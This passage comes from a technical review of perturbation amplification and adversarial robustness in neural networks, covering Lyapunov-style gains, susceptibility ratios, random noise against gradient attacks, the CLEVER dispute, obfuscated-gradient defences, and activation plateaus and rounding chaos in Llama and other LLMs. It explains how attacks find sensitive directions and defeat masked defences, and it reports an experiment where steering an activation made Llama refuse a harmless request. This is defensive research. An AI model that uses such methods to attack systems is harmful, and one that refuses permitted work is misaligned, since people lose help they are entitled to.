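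| 10 | 0.00045 | 2.5 | 1 |

The second classifier looks about 460 times more stable than the first at the input and five times less stable at the boundary, although an attacker has to cover the same distance in both.

With three classes, the gain of the probabilities can have a local minimum at the boundary. Suppose the clouds sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and consider a point on the boundary between two classes that each have probability a, which leaves 1 − 2a for the third. Panahi and colleagues proved that, along a path crossing the boundary at this point, the gain has a local maximum there if a is above about 0.379 and a local minimum if a is below that. The minimum occurs near the centre of the triangle, where the third class has a probability above about 24% and a small change could lead to any of the three answers. A small trained network showed the same switch, with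 a dip at a = 0.35 and a peak at a = 0.40.

The direction of greatest stretching was more dependable than the amount of stretching. It pointed straight across the decision boundary on both sides of the switch and for both two-class losses. An attacker can use this direction to find an attack, but can't tell from it how large the perturbation must be.

Much of the growth at hidden layers may not affect the decision. Panahi and colleagues separate the largest gain of the hidden activation from its *task-visible* part, the gain along the one direction that the final layer uses. In their example, a network's hidden activation has two entries, tanh(x) and tanh(2(x − 1)), where x is one coordinate of the input. The final layer uses only the first entry, so the boundary is at x = 0. There, the visible gain is 1 and the total gain is 1.01. At x = 1, the visible gain falls to 0.42 while the total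 gain rises to 2.04.

A map of hidden exponents would show the ridge near x = 1, where the decision doesn't change. An attacker who can alter only the input can't use the extra growth there, because it doesn't affect the final layer's output. But changing the final layer's weights could make the output depend on that growth, so total hidden gain may be more relevant to attacks on weights than on inputs.

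The same network shows how far off an estimate of attack size can be. At x = 1, the logit is 0.76 and the true distance to the boundary is 1. Dividing the logit by the total hidden gain gives 0.37, which is much too small. Dividing by the visible gain, the correct gain for the first-order formula, gives 1.81, which is much too large because the logit flattens out away from the boundary.

### Total growth under attack

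Kent measured more directly how much networks amplify attacks. For each image, the attack takes five gradient steps to push the output as far as possible from its original value, while keeping the perturbation at a fixed size. The susceptibility ratio is the size of the resulting change in the output divided by the size of the perturbation. Both sizes are the root mean square of the vector's entries, so that vectors of different lengths can be compared. A model's overall ratio is the geometric mean over many images and perturbation sizes.

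In a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of 101 kinds of food, the perturbations grew about 747-fold, an exponent of 0.368 per layer. This ratio stayed fairly stable when the perturbation size varied by a factor of 1,000. Kent then built plain convolutional networks of different depths. The table shows the ratios for those with 32 channels, and its last column shows the logarithm of the trained network's ratio divided by the number of layers.

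| Layers | Ratio, untrained | Ratio, trained | Exponent per layer, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 579 | 3.18 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1,470 | 1.82 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 2,144 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 15 | 2,361 | 0.49 |
| 32 | 109 | 3,163 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 96 | 2,046 | 0.12 |

In untrained networks, the ratio grew roughly exponentially with depth up to 32 layers, much as chaos theory would suggest. The trained networks had much higher ratios, but these levelled off with depth. Kent tested the untrained networks on random noise and the trained ones on photographs, so training may not account for the whole difference. Adding channels had little consistent effect. Standard ResNets became only slightly more susceptible with depth, with a ratio of 781 at 18 layers and 847 at 152.

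Models with higher ratios tended to be less accurate under attack, with a correlation of −0.911 at a perturbation size of 0.01. The exponent per layer would be a poor substitute for the ratio, because it is highest for the two-layer network, which had the lowest ratio and withstood attacks about as well as the ResNets. Kent also considers total growth more relevant than the exponent to both attackers and defenders.

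The correlation is strong, but it comes mostly from the plain networks. Among the ResNets, whose ratios are all similar, Kent found only a minor link with accuracy. The plain networks differ mainly in depth, so other quantities that change with depth might also have correlated with accuracy. Kent did not compare the ratio with a simpler baseline such as the logit margin.

Calling the ratio a predictor is also problematic, because measuring it requires attacking the network. It may still save work if attacks at one size predict the results at another, which is plausible because the ratio is stable across sizes. But gradient masking would distort both the ratio and the accuracy figures, since both depend on the same kind of gradient attack.

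Kent uses the margin to estimate how large a perturbation an image can withstand. The estimate is the distance from the network's output to the nearest point where two categories tie, divided by the model's ratio. In Kent's example, the top two of five logits are 2.1 and 0.6. They tie if each moves by 0.75, which is a root-mean-square distance of 0.474 over the five logits. With a ratio of 25, the estimated perturbation size is 0.019. Kent warns that this is well above any size that could be guaranteed safe, since the ratio is an average and some images will have much higher gain. Because every image shares the same ratio, the estimate ranks images by the margin alone.

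Kent is sceptical of such estimates. Suppose an attack lowers one model's confidence in the right answer from 0.9 to 0.6 and another's from 0.55 to 0.45. Only the second model changes its answer, but Kent argues that it could reasonably count as more robust because its probabilities moved less. That makes sense for tasks without a clear-cut decision, such as generating images, but the second model is the easier target for an attacker who wants to change the decision.

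### Training against large exponents

If large exponents made networks easy to attack, training that lowers them should help. In 2026, researchers tried this on neural ODEs, networks in which the activation changes continuously according to a learned differential equation instead of moving from layer to layer. They added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

penalty = γ × the average of max(λ(x), δ) over the training inputs x

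Here λ(x) is the largest exponent at x between time 0 and a chosen time T₁, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The threshold δ, set to 0.05, keeps training from pushing exponents down once they are low enough.

The networks ran from time 0 to time 10 on the standard two moons task, which is to separate two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. When the penalty covered the whole run, one network's exponents fell by a similar amount almost everywhere, but its predictions barely changed because the final layer, which the penalty did not cover, had adjusted to compensate for the smaller distances between activations. Liang and Huang saw similar compensation when batch normalisation layers grew as the other layers shrank.

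Restricting the penalty to the early part of the run worked better. With T₁ = 2, the ridge near the centre of the plane disappeared and the band of inputs with a confidence between 40% and 60% widened. A second network, whose weights changed in five stages during the run, gave similar results with T₁ = 6. The shorter penalty also required less computation, which grows with the square of T₁.

The researchers reported no loss of accuracy, although two moons is so easy that a modest loss of capability might not show. Their main evidence of greater robustness is the wider band of low confidence. An attack that only just crosses the boundary would produce a low-confidence answer, which a defender could flag or reject. But widening the band doesn't by itself move the boundary further from the data, so an attacker who only needs to change the answer may find it no harder.

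Panahi and colleagues tried to concentrate growth at the boundary instead of suppressing it everywhere. Their fine-tuning method penalises visible gain that does not decrease away from the boundary, hidden growth that does not affect the final layer's output, and changes to the logits the network had already learned. They compared it with further ordinary training on the two moons dataset, starting both from the same small network. After ordinary training, 924 of 4,813 test points had a higher hidden gain than the nearest point on the boundary, compared with 6 after the new method. Accuracy was almost identical, at 96.94% and 96.96% respectively.

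The median estimated distance to the boundary was 2.18 with the new method and 0.95 with ordinary training, which Panahi and colleagues describe as improved robustness. But they estimate distance by dividing the logit by its local gradient norm, which gave 1.81 for a true distance of 1 in their two-entry example. Fine-tuning that lowers the gain away from the boundary tends to inflate this estimate. The method was also designed to leave the boundary in place, so much of the apparent improvement probably comes from a flatter logit around the data, and an attacker may have to move the input about as far as before.

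## Classifiers that look stable under random noise

Testing a classifier with random noise is a more common way to overestimate the distance to a decision boundary than dividing a margin by a misleading gradient. People add noise to the inputs, see few mistakes and conclude that the classifier is stable. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) explains why that conclusion can be badly wrong.

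### Why noise misses a nearby boundary

Suppose an image consists of n numbers and lies at a distance ε from a flat decision boundary. An attacker needs a perturbation of length ε, pointed straight at the boundary. Sutton and colleagues proved that noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius δ around the image lands on the other side with a probability of at most

½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. If the noise is ten times as long as the attack, the bound on the probability that it crosses the boundary is about one in ten million. If the noise is five times as long, the bound is about 3 in 10²⁸. These probabilities are small because a random vector is nearly parallel to the boundary, as in the earlier 1,000-dimensional example.

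Sutton and colleagues then replaced the single image with two classes of data. Each class fills a ball of radius 1, the centres are 2ε apart, and the classifier splits the space halfway between them. In two or three dimensions, balls this close overlap so much that the classifier does little better than guessing. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat slice through its centre, so almost every point is on the correct side, about ε from the boundary.

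With ε = 0.05 and 10,000 dimensions, the formulas give an error rate below 2 in a million if the points are spread evenly. A well-aimed perturbation of length 0.1 changes the answer for more than 99.999% of points, while a random one of the same length changes it for at most about 0.003%.

This classifier doesn't need to amplify perturbations, because its score can be the coordinate that runs from one centre to the other, which has a gain of 1. Sutton and colleagues point out that networks without large Jacobian norms can therefore still be vulnerable.

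In a second model, each class is one half of a ball, and the halves are 2ε apart. This gap, called a margin, is a distance in input space. If ε is zero and n is 10,000, typical points lie about 0.01 from the boundary. Random noise of length 1 moves a point about that far toward or away from the boundary, so it changes roughly a quarter of the answers, and this fraction does not shrink as n grows. If ε is 0.05, typical points lie about 0.06 from the boundary, and the noise changes fewer than one answer in a million. The gap makes the classifier a little harder to attack but makes its weakness almost impossible to find with random noise.

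### Attacks and noise on real images

Sutton and colleagues tested this on small convolutional networks, each trained to tell two categories apart, and on two ready-made ImageNet classifiers. They attacked each image along the gradient of the loss and recorded the shortest perturbation that changed its classification. Then they tried 2,000 random perturbations, scaled to a multiple of that length. The table's noise columns give the share of attackable images that at least one of these random perturbations flipped. For the two-category networks, the figures are medians over several pairs of categories.

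| Test images | Attack succeeded | Noise, 2× as long | Noise, 5× | Noise, 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 1.4% |

Even the last column overstates how often noise works, because an image counts if just one of 2,000 perturbations changes the answer. For one picture of an aeroplane, only four of the 2,000 longest perturbations did. Consistent with the theory, noise was least effective on ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 numbers each.

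On CIFAR-10, however, noise succeeded far more often than the theorem's upper bound for a flat boundary at the distance the attack suggested. Under those assumptions, noise ten times as long as the attack should have flipped at most about 0.02% of images. The attack probably overestimated the distance, since it searched along only one direction per image. If the boundary were half as far away, noise would cross it five or six times in 2,000 tries. The boundary may also curve towards the image.

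Training on noisy images did not reliably make the classifiers harder to attack. The strongest noise that Sutton and colleagues tried lowered test accuracy on all nine CIFAR-10 pairs. The share of correctly classified images that they could successfully attack fell on four pairs and rose on five. For automobiles and birds, accuracy dropped from 96.7% to 88.4%, while the attackable share rose from 86% to 99%.

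### Between random and worst-case noise

Seven years earlier, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had calculated how much larger random noise must be than an attack to change a classifier's output. They considered a "semi-random" attacker who can choose the best perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. With m = 1 this is a single random direction, and with m = d it is an ordinary attack.

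On average, a random subspace contains a fraction m/d of the gradient's squared length. The usable gradient is therefore shorter by a factor of √(m/d), and by the first-order formula the perturbation has to be longer by a factor of √(d/m). For an ImageNet picture, this gives:

| Dimensions the attacker can use | Length needed, relative to an ordinary attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 388 |
| 10 | 123 |
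| 100 | 39 |
| 1,505 (1% of them) | 10 |
| 150,528 (all) | 1 |

The first row varies a lot between random directions, while the later rows vary much less. An attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long, which may still be too small for a person to see.

Fawzi and colleagues checked the formula on four classifiers, using 1,000 images for each and subspaces with as few as 1% of the dimensions. The measured lengths averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. The formula assumes that the boundary curves little, and the permitted curvature shrinks in proportion to m/d, so the assumption is hardest to satisfy for purely random noise. They could not measure curvature directly in so many dimensions, but the boundaries looked nearly flat in two-dimensional slices, except where several categories met.

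The scaling also limits Sutton and colleagues' conclusion that defences based on random noise need exponentially many samples to find a single mistake. This is true of noise with a fixed total length, but many such defences use a fixed amount of noise *per pixel*, so its total length grows as √n. If the standard deviation per pixel equals ε, the noise crosses a flat boundary at distance ε 16% of the time in any number of dimensions. However, so much noise may ruin the picture, and the boundary may not stay flat that far out.

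### The dispute over CLEVER

Following the gradient avoids the weakness of random noise, unless gradient masking has made the gradient too small, too noisy or too far off in direction to help. In 2018, researchers disagreed about whether masking undermines CLEVER, a robustness score based on sampled gradient norms.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) presents CLEVER, a method for measuring robustness without running an attack. For each rival category, CLEVER divides the margin by the largest gradient norm in a ball around the image. If that maximum were exact, no perturbation within the ball that was shorter than the quotient could make the rival category win. Nobody can search the whole ball, so CLEVER computes gradients at 500 batches of 1,024 random points and keeps the largest norm from each batch. It then fits a distribution with a finite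 upper end to these 500 values and uses that end as the estimate of the maximum.

The estimate was sometimes too optimistic even without deliberate masking. On the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, the score exceeded the length of a successful attack for up to 25% of images, which a true lower bound could never do. The average score was also too high in five of the 33 comparisons of Euclidean length. Three of those five involved a digit classifier whose neurons have a maximum output. The neurons' slopes drop to zero at that maximum, which may have masked the gradient. Random sampling may also have contributed, because random points in a high-dimensional ball rarely lie in the direction an attacker would take.

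CLEVER ranked networks moderately well. Among four CIFAR-10 networks, it reversed the order of the two hardest to attack and ranked the other two correctly. Among four digit classifiers, it gave the lowest score to the second hardest to attack.

The objection to CLEVER extends beyond Goodfellow's staircase, which shows how extreme the error can become. An attack gives an upper limit on the size of the smallest harmful perturbation, since a better attack may find a smaller one. A security guarantee needs a lower limit, which CLEVER only estimates, so a high score does not guarantee security. Computers also round every number, so any function they compute is a fine staircase, and the CLEVER score does not show when this matters.

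The staircase with ramps is less of a practical threat. In Goodfellow's illustration, each ramp is a fifth as wide as a step and five times as steep as the original function. At each sampled point, about a fifth of an image's pixels would sit on a ramp, raising the measured gradient norm by a factor of about 2.2, so CLEVER would make the network look more fragile. For 512,000 samples of a CIFAR-10 image to miss the ramps, the ramps would have to be over a billion times narrower than the steps. In single-precision arithmetic, ramps that narrow would be indistinguishable from jumps.

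In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that the score is a tool for developers, who know what their network does to its input. A developer can run the staircase as usual but compute gradients as if it left the input unchanged. The researchers tested this on an ImageNet classifier with two transformations that mask gradients. For the second most likely category, the average score was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 with coarser colours and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so the masking no longer produced a falsely high score.

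This deals with the staircase, but Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might work for someone who knew the cause of the masking and removed it. The reply gives no method for detecting unintentional masking. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also accepted the objection, calling it a soundness problem.

CLEVER is still in use. Luo and colleagues present it in their 2026 review as a way to estimate local Lipschitz constants, and Zhang and colleagues computed it alongside their Fisher metric, using only 100 sampled points per image. Nobody appears to have repeated the staircase test on recent architectures.

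### Defences that only broke the attack

Masking was already common among published defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for masking that results from a defence's design. Some used steps without a useful derivative, some added randomness, and others ran such long computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Attacks adapted to each defence broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

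One defence replaced each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones. Combined with adversarial training, it seemed to keep accuracy at 80% under attack, but an attack adapted to the defence reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept accuracy at about 50%, so adding the encoding made the network weaker.

Masking can also inflate measured gain. In one defence that randomly switched off neurons, gradients exploded because the calculations divided by numbers close to zero. A Jacobian norm computed from those gradients would have suggested enormous amplification, but the gradients were useless to an attacker until Athalye and colleagues fixed the calculation, after which their attack reduced accuracy to zero.

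They also list warning signs of masking. For example, a single-step gradient attack may succeed more often than a multi-step one, random search may find harmful perturbations that a gradient attack misses, or attacks may fail even when the perturbation size is unlimited. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can show none of these signs and still depend on masking.

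The problem persists in recent work, sometimes in classifiers with no defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers, trained on voting data, that became so confident that their gradients were rounded to exactly zero. They looked robust until the attack used a different loss function. *Keep It Real* (2025) examined defences that compress an image before classifying it. For one of them, replacing the gradient with random noise made little difference to the attack's results, so its apparent robustness came from masking.

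### Measuring the worst direction at a realistic size

A useful measurement of amplification therefore has to search for the worst direction instead of averaging over random ones. This distinction also matters for the activations of language models. The measurement should use perturbations as large as an attacker could make, which would also reveal masking like the staircase's.

Comparing the gradient with measured changes is a sensible check, but the choice of direction matters. *DRIFT* (2025) compares them along ten random directions per image, with three step sizes. The median gradient norm for an ImageNet classifier was 1.67. At the usual input size, the slope along a random direction would be about 0.004. The reported mismatch was between 0.001 and 0.01, so unless that figure is a proportion, the error was about as large as the slope itself. Testing along the gradient would give a much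 clearer signal.

Different attacks fail on different images, so Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring each image by the attack that works best on it. Suppose one attack succeeds on 60 of 100 images and another on 50, with 30 in common. Each attack alone leaves at least 40 images looking safe, but only 20 survive both. The gap can be large in practice. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, cites a benchmark of 16 models and nine attacks in which worst-case accuracy was below random guessing, even where average accuracy had improved.

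Certified upper bounds on the local Lipschitz constant avoid masking because they cover every point in a region. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) reports that its bounds broadly agreed with failure rates under attack. On a digit classifier, they guaranteed robustness out to distances that were, on average, 6.14 times as long as those from a trivial bound. Such bounds are hard to compute for large networks. For those networks, using several methods to search for the worst perturbation direction at a realistic size takes nearly as much compute as an attack, and the main reason to measure amplification was to save compute.

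## Language models that absorb some small changes and amplify others

Experiments on language models seem to disagree about whether the models absorb or amplify small changes. Several studies since 2024 have found that a model's output barely changes when researchers slightly alter an activation. Others have found that transformer blocks enlarge perturbations, and that an error in the last digit of a stored number can spread through a whole network. Studies on both sides used versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

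None of these studies measured how often attacks succeed. They are relevant because researchers need to know which amplification to measure before they can use it to predict attacks, and the right choice seems to depend heavily on the size and direction of the perturbation.

### Activation plateaus

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved one prompt's activation towards another's, using the activations at the last token after the first layer. They tried 50 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two. From each point they ran the rest of the model and recorded how far the final activation had moved, as a fraction of the distance it moved by the end of the line.

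One test on the small model Qwen2-0.5B used two versions of a sentence about a house, one ending in "was very" and the other in "was in". As the activation moved along a straight line from one version's to the other's, the output hardly changed at first, jumped near the middle and then hardly changed again. The flat stretches are activation plateaus, regions around a normal activation where changes barely affect the output. When the two endings were close in meaning, such as "mist" and "dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues took this to mean that both prompts lay in the same region.

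They then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Models with random weights gave almost straight lines. The jump became sharper with training and was sharper in larger models. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

When the jump is sharper, the model damps changes more on the plateaus and amplifies them more at the jump. The curve always climbs from 0 to 1, so its average slope is 1. If it is flat for the first 40% and the last 40% of the line, the slope in between must average 5. The average gain along the line is therefore the same for models with and without plateaus.

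A Jacobian computed at a normal activation may describe only a small part of that activation's plateau, because the Jacobian can change whenever a gate does. A gate is a number that controls how much of a signal passes through a feed-forward block. Between two dissimilar prompts, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign, although the output usually crossed only one boundary.

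In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied larger changes in newer models. They rotated activations in a full circle, keeping their length fixed, and measured how fast the output of a few layers changed. The output changed slowly around activations from real text and fastest about 90 degrees away in either direction.

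A barrier of fast movement separated two real activations on a circle passing through both. Synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance usually shared a single slow region. A randomly chosen real pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen synthetic pair between 94% and 99.6% of the time, depending on the model. The speed at the activation itself did not distinguish real from synthetic, so measuring the gain at one point would have missed the difference.

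Finlayson and colleagues also found that synthetic activations gradually came to behave like real ones as they passed through more layers, which they interpret as error correction. In some experiments they removed the surrounding text to isolate the feed-forward blocks, which they believe do most of the correcting.

Error correction of this kind could help an attacker as well as a defender. If the later layers pull an activation towards the nearest normal region, then once a perturbation pushes the activation across a barrier, those layers may pull it the rest of the way into a different region. In one example, moving a single activation of Llama 3 8B Instruct into the region typical of refusals made the model refuse a harmless request.

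### Plateaus in GPT-2 and the choice of baseline

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, perturbed activations entering layer 6 of the smallest GPT-2 model, using about 2 million tokens of web text. They increased the length of the perturbation from 0 to 101 and measured the KL divergence between the original and new next-token predictions. Two ordinary activations at this layer are about 82 apart on average, so the longest perturbations moved an activation farther than replacing it with another would on average.

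The divergence typically stayed low at first and then rose more steadily. For one type of direction, it stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply, so a test that stopped at 40 would have made that direction look harmless.

The flat start is weaker evidence for plateaus than it looks, because KL divergence grows with the square of the perturbation's length when the perturbation is small, as the Fisher information formula implies. A perturbation a tenth as long gives a hundredth of the divergence, even in a network whose logits respond in exact proportion to the perturbation. Janiak and colleagues measured distance instead, so their curves do not have this problem.

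Lee and Heimersheim also corrected an earlier experiment, in which GPT-2 had seemed more sensitive to a push towards another real activation than to a push towards a random one with similar statistics. Both pushes subtracted part of the original activation, which itself had a large effect. When Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two unrelated activations, real and random ones had almost the same effect. Both still changed the output more than a direction chosen uniformly at random, so whether a direction seems to have an unusually large effect can depend on the baseline.

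### Error correction for particular features

One theory of why networks have plateaus starts from superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A feature here is a property such as the language of the text or the gender of a character. With more features than dimensions, their directions must overlap, so each active feature causes faint false signals in others. A network that computes with these features needs to suppress the false signals without suppressing real ones, so it should be more sensitive to a change along a single feature's direction than to a change that mixes several directions.

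Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They estimated each feature's direction by averaging the differences in activations between paired prompts that differed in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated activations at an early layer towards one of these directions, or towards a mixture of two, and recorded the angle at which the change near the end of the model passed a threshold.

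Suppose a perturbation has a component s₁ along one direction and s₂ along another, and that t₁ and t₂ are the amounts needed to pass the threshold along each direction alone. The researchers fitted the exponent p in

(s₁/t₁)^p + (s₂/t₂)^p = 1.

If p is 2, a mixture works as well as a pure direction when each is measured against its own threshold. If p is above 2, a mixture has to be longer to have the same effect. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B.

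| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting prompts | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| Directions found by searching for a large effect | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Differences between random activations | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to break each activation vector down into a few features. The directions it finds, like those found by contrasting prompts, are estimates of the features the model uses.

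The result for contrasting prompts held in five other models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and with different layers, thresholds and measures of the output. The exponent p also fell steadily towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from the estimated features. In a small artificial network whose true features were known, p was between 3 and 3.4, but moderately misaligned directions lowered it to between 2.3 and 2.6. The true exponent in language models may therefore be higher than measured.

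The measured effect is small, however. By the formula, if two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture of them has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as a pure direction. With p = 2.42 that is about 6% longer, and no value of p can make it more than 41% longer. Individual directions differed much more. Measured by KL divergence, the most responsive direction was up to about 70 times as responsive as the least. An attacker would therefore gain much more from finding a sensitive direction than from avoiding mixtures.

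A Jacobian also should not be able to reveal an exponent above 2. For very small perturbations, the squared change in the output is a quadratic function of the perturbation, so the boundary is an ellipse. An outward bulge should come from the model's nonlinear response to larger perturbations.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that plateaus may have a cause other than error correction. Networks may have learned to be robust around normal activations, or they may push unusual activations back towards a lower-dimensional surface on which the normal ones lie. The results for p would still show that networks treat some directions differently, but not that this corrects errors. In the researchers' preliminary tests, searching for directions with a high p also found some that did not behave like features.

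### Gains inside transformer blocks

The evidence for amplification is more direct. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) computed the Jacobians of the parts of each transformer block in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and repeated the analysis on the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini. The spectral norms of the attention and feed-forward parts exceeded 1 at every layer. The feed-forward part also enlarged *random* perturbations on average, except in the first few layers.

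Attention can pass on a perturbation through the tokens' values and through the attention weights. If the weights stay fixed, the output is a weighted average of the perturbed values, and averaging does not amplify anything by itself. But the perturbation also changes the weights, and therefore which tokens the model draws on. Jaca and colleagues found that attention stayed spread over several tokens, which leaves room for the weights to shift. The largest gain over the whole sequence grew roughly with the square root of its length.

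A complete block's amplification can differ from these gains because a normalisation step before each part divides the activation by its root-mean-square size. This step also removes any perturbation that only makes the activation longer or shorter. If the root-mean-square size is 10, a perturbation reaches the feed-forward part at no more than a tenth of its original length, so a gain of 5 there would add a change at most half as long as the original perturbation to the residual stream.

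The residual connection then adds this result to the original perturbation δ. If A is the Jacobian of the added part, including normalisation, the squared length of the total is

‖δ + Aδ‖² = ‖δ‖² + ‖Aδ‖² + 2δ·Aδ.

The last term can be negative. The perturbation doubles if Aδ equals δ and disappears if Aδ equals −δ, although the added part has a gain of 1 in both cases. The spectral norm of the added part therefore does not determine whether a block amplifies an error or corrects it. This may explain why Finlayson and colleagues could attribute error correction mainly to feed-forward blocks while Jaca and colleagues found the same kind of block expansive, but neither study tested this explanation. Because Aδ can reinforce δ as well as cancel it, residual connections do not reliably counteract expansion, although Jaca and colleagues list them alongside normalisation as doing so.

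Jaca and colleagues also followed perturbations of a fixed size through the whole model. The perturbations grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size in the middle layers and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, their size was proportional to the initial size raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, almost exactly the exponent of 1 that a Jacobian predicts.

### Why the layers' gains do not multiply

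*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* tracked amplification in two small Pythia models during training. It used eight 16-token prompts to estimate the largest gain of each layer and of all layers together. In the table, the per-layer exponents are corrected for growth in the residual stream's norm, but the total gains, calculated from the published exponents for the whole stack, are not.

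| Model | Mean exponent per layer: untrained | Trained | Total gain: untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M (6 layers) | 0.75 | 2.32 | about 190 | about 740 |
| Pythia-160M (12 layers) | 0.59 | 2.17 | about 220 | about 1,050 |

Training made individual layers far more expansive. After the correction, the average layer of the trained Pythia-160M stretched its most amplified direction almost ninefold. The trained model's total uncorrected gain was only about 1,050, because consecutive layers usually stretched different directions most. If every layer had stretched the same direction most, the gain would have been roughly 50 trillion.

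Fernando and Guitchounts found the same lack of alignment in Llama 3.1 8B, where the leading directions of neighbouring layers overlapped about as little as random directions do. They used the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that account for most of the squared gain, to measure how unevenly gain was spread. The effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together, out of a possible 4,096.

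The concentration comes largely from training. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank of the whole stack was about 326 with random weights and 42 after training. Random perturbations of a trained model would therefore miss most of its amplification. Fernando and Guitchounts did not measure how the most amplified directions affect the logits.

### Rounding errors

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so almost every calculation in a network involves a small rounding error. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to perturbations of about that size in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B. They changed a prompt's embedding, the vector that enters the first layer, and measured the final activation before the logits.

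In the early layers, a tiny perturbation either disappeared completely or grew rapidly, which the researchers call an avalanche effect. Its fate depended on whether it was large enough to survive rounding. They describe three regimes:

- In the constant regime, the perturbation disappears and every bit of the output stays the same.
- In the chaotic regime, rounding errors account for most of the change in the output.
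- In the signal-dominated regime, the perturbation is large enough for the model's real response to outweigh the rounding errors.

For the prompt "The capital of France is", the largest singular value of Llama's Jacobian was 615.3, the second was 386.9, the 50th was 31.1 and the smallest was about 3 × 10⁻⁹. Perturbations of length 0.1 grew more in directions with larger singular values, as expected. But perturbations of length 10⁻¹⁰ grew by similar amounts even in directions with very different singular values.

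Islam and colleagues then searched along each of the 4,096 singular directions for the largest perturbation that left every bit of the final activation unchanged. Its size averaged about 9 × 10⁻¹¹ and varied little between the most and least amplified directions. They call this universal instability, but the test detects a change in any bit, which may not change the token the model chooses.

Rounding errors can explain why direction stops mattering for very small perturbations. Suppose that once a perturbation survives rounding, it triggers rounding errors that change the output by about 0.0001, regardless of direction. Dividing that change by a perturbation of 10⁻¹⁰ gives an apparent gain of a million, while dividing it by 0.1 gives a gain of 0.001. Along the most amplified direction, the real response is 615 times the perturbation, so it exceeds the change from rounding errors once the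 perturbation is longer than about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. The 0.0001 is illustrative, but close to the largest change that Islam and colleagues saw in one of their experiments.

That experiment used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard safety test set. Across a sweep of tiny perturbations to Llama's input, the average change in output per unit of perturbation was 3.78 million. Most steps changed nothing, so the median was zero, and the high average came from a few small jumps. Over the whole sweep, the final activation moved by at most about 0.0001 and the reported margin between the top two logits stayed at 0.6175, so the perturbations had no visible effect on the model's decision.

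The result was different when they constructed an input for which the top two tokens were almost tied. They varied it over a square grid in steps of 10⁻¹⁰, and about 16% of neighbouring points gave different tokens, so even a rounding error can change the token near a tie. The grid contained roughly 800 separate regions, and it was about equally fragmented when one of its axes was the least amplified direction.

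Averaging removed most of the rounding noise. A single estimate of the gain along the most amplified direction was more than 900, but the average over 100 slightly different inputs was about 600, close to the true value of 615. Anyone who estimates gain by perturbing a model therefore has to use perturbations large enough that rounding error doesn't dominate the result.

The singular values also suggest that directions outside the bottleneck found by Fernando and Guitchounts can still be amplified. The top two account for most of the squared gain of the first 50, but the 50th direction still has a gain of 31. These values alone imply a root-mean-square gain of at least 12 over random directions. Part of that gain may only reflect a difference in scale between embeddings and final activations, which Islam and colleagues did not correct for.

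Rounding errors can make the same prompt produce different text on different hardware. An ordinary attacker would find them hard to use, since changing a token in a prompt is a far larger perturbation than 10⁻¹⁰. Bit flips in stored weights can also be far larger than rounding errors, so we can infer little about hardware faults from these results. Islam and colleagues leave the connection with adversarial attacks to future work.

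### From layers to generated tokens

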